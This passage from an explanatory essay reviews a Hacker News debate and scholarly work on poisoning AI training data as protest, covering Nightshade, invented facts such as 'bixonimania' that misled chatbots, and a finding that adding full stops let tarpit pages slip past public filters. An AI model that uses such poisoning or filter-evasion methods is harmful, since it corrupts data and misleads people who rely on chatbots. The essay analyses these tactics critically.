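People also argued about data poisoning in a long Hacker News thread that began on 20 April 2026, five days after the article appeared. They were discussing a blog post by someone who welcomed resistance to AI, and were not replying to Tanner, Vered and Cadman. Many of them write software for a living, so the thread is a poor guide to public opinion.

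Participants mainly disputed whether poisoning can keep working despite filtering. One participant, vidarh, argued that any publicly available poisoning method can be used to defeat itself. A developer can run the method on clean data, train a detector on the results, and remove whatever it flags. The detector does not have to be precise, because a developer can accept losing some good data. On this view, poisoning works for long only if the method stays secret.

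Others found the argument too hasty. One pointed out that some patterns are easy to create but practically impossible for a model to learn to recognise, such as the scrambled codes cryptographers derive from a text. Vidarh conceded that there were exceptions, but replied that poison must differ noticeably from clean data to have any effect.

Vidarh's argument is strong against Nightshade, since anyone can use the tool to make enough examples to train a detector. It is weaker against false facts. A detector might learn the style of Poison Fountain's documents, but it could not distinguish an invented baseball team from a real one without data on which teams exist.

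The argument also applies to filters, as vidarh acknowledged for spam, where senders can test their messages against the filter until they get through. Zhang and colleagues later found that public filters kept only 16.4% of one set of pages generated by a crawler tarpit, but kept 91.9% after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. One participant in the Hacker News thread had called filtering obvious garbage "a completely solved problem". That is not true of the public filters, though AI companies can keep theirs secret and may use better ones.

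A participant called kibwen thought the real question was whether developers would bother to remove the poison. Kibwen argued that companies earn little from accurate answers about how to finish the video game *Dark Souls* as fast as possible, so they might not remove poison on that subject. Vidarh replied that poison on a subject nobody cares about does not matter. Kibwen answered that it would matter to the players, because a small community could keep its knowledge from people who only ask chatbots.

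Data poisoning could plausibly work on an obscure subject, because there are few true pages to outweigh the false ones. But this has little to do with the Monash article's larger aims, such as preventing mass unemployment. That would require damaging the abilities that companies sell, which they have the most reason to repair.

Some participants tried poisoning in the discussion itself. They agreed that the video game *Fortnite* does not exist, and one attributed the game to a *Star Trek* character made of carrot cake. Another recalled that members had invented a game years earlier to fool future models, but had forgotten its name. When the name, Qwitzatteracht, came up again, a chatbot apparently took it for a misspelling of a term from the novel *Dune*. This failure is only weak evidence against the article's suggestion that joking online can poison data.

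A more worrying example was "bixonimania", a disease invented by a researcher. Two blog posts and two fake academic papers were enough to make several chatbots describe it as real. Other participants objected that the chatbots had probably found these pages by searching the web, and that no accurate pages competed with them because the word was made up. But one quoted a report that ChatGPT had also mentioned the disease to people who had never heard of it and had asked about discoloured eyelids. If so, the false pages could mislead someone with a real complaint, the sort of harm the Monash authors feared.

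Participants also disagreed about what would count as success. The blog's author had compared poisoning to textile workers' destruction of power looms. One reader objected that breaking a loom takes much less work than building one, whereas writing false pages by hand takes more work than filtering them out with a cheap language model. Another thought the poisoners would already have won if developers had to stop collecting everything and pay people to select their data. Nightshade's makers hoped for a similar outcome.

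One participant compared poison to a "Beware of Dog" sign that might persuade crawlers to respect a site's instructions. The objection to this was that a crawler has to download a page before anyone can tell it is poisoned, so the owner's server still carries the load. Another participant suspected that much of this traffic came from chatbots looking up pages for their users, because a company collecting training data doesn't need to fetch the same page hundreds of times a day. If so, poison would do little for owners who mainly want less traffic.

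The thread came closest to the article's moral question when participants argued about copyright. One remembered when hackers fought restrictions on copying and was surprised to see them defend ownership now. Another, who had been part of that movement, said they had wanted to protect individual creators from large corporations, and would not have supported the movement had they known that corporations would use the same freedom to replace those creators. On this view, the complaint against AI companies is more about power than copying, which is also how Tanner, Vered and Cadman present it.

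### Other views of poisoning as resistance

Some opponents of AI crawlers object to poisoning. Xe Iaso makes Anubis, a tool that forces visiting programs to solve a computing puzzle before they can read a page. In an interview described in heise's *Like peeing in the sea*, Iaso compared poisoning to urinating in the sea, which one person cannot change, and said it may waste resources. Iaso has a rival tool to promote. heise's writer added that the water might suffer if people everywhere did the same. So far, many more people have chosen to block crawlers than to poison them. By July 2025, over a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers, according to Zhang and colleagues.

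Poisoning as resistance also appears in academic work with no evident connection to the article. Schöttner's slides from Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute, *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (2026), start with an artist who objects to an image generator and considers asking crawlers to stay away before turning to poison. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper about disguising text from machines, calls poisoning "an approximate response" to unequal ownership of data, its exploitation and violations of privacy. But the paper is hardly a call for a campaign, since it recommends "a state of mind, not vigilantism".

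The older view of poisoning as an attack remains common. Anand was still presenting it as a problem for business security on 4 December 2026, and Schwartz's TechRadar article warned of collateral damage. Gyevnár and colleagues took the firmest position in their study of AI agents misled by altered data sets. They kept their own altered data behind a password and wrote that they did not advocate such poisoning "under any circumstances". They were writing about false scientific data that other people might rely on, so their position may not contradict the Monash authors' "in some cases", and their objection has much less force against an artist who cloaks her own painting.
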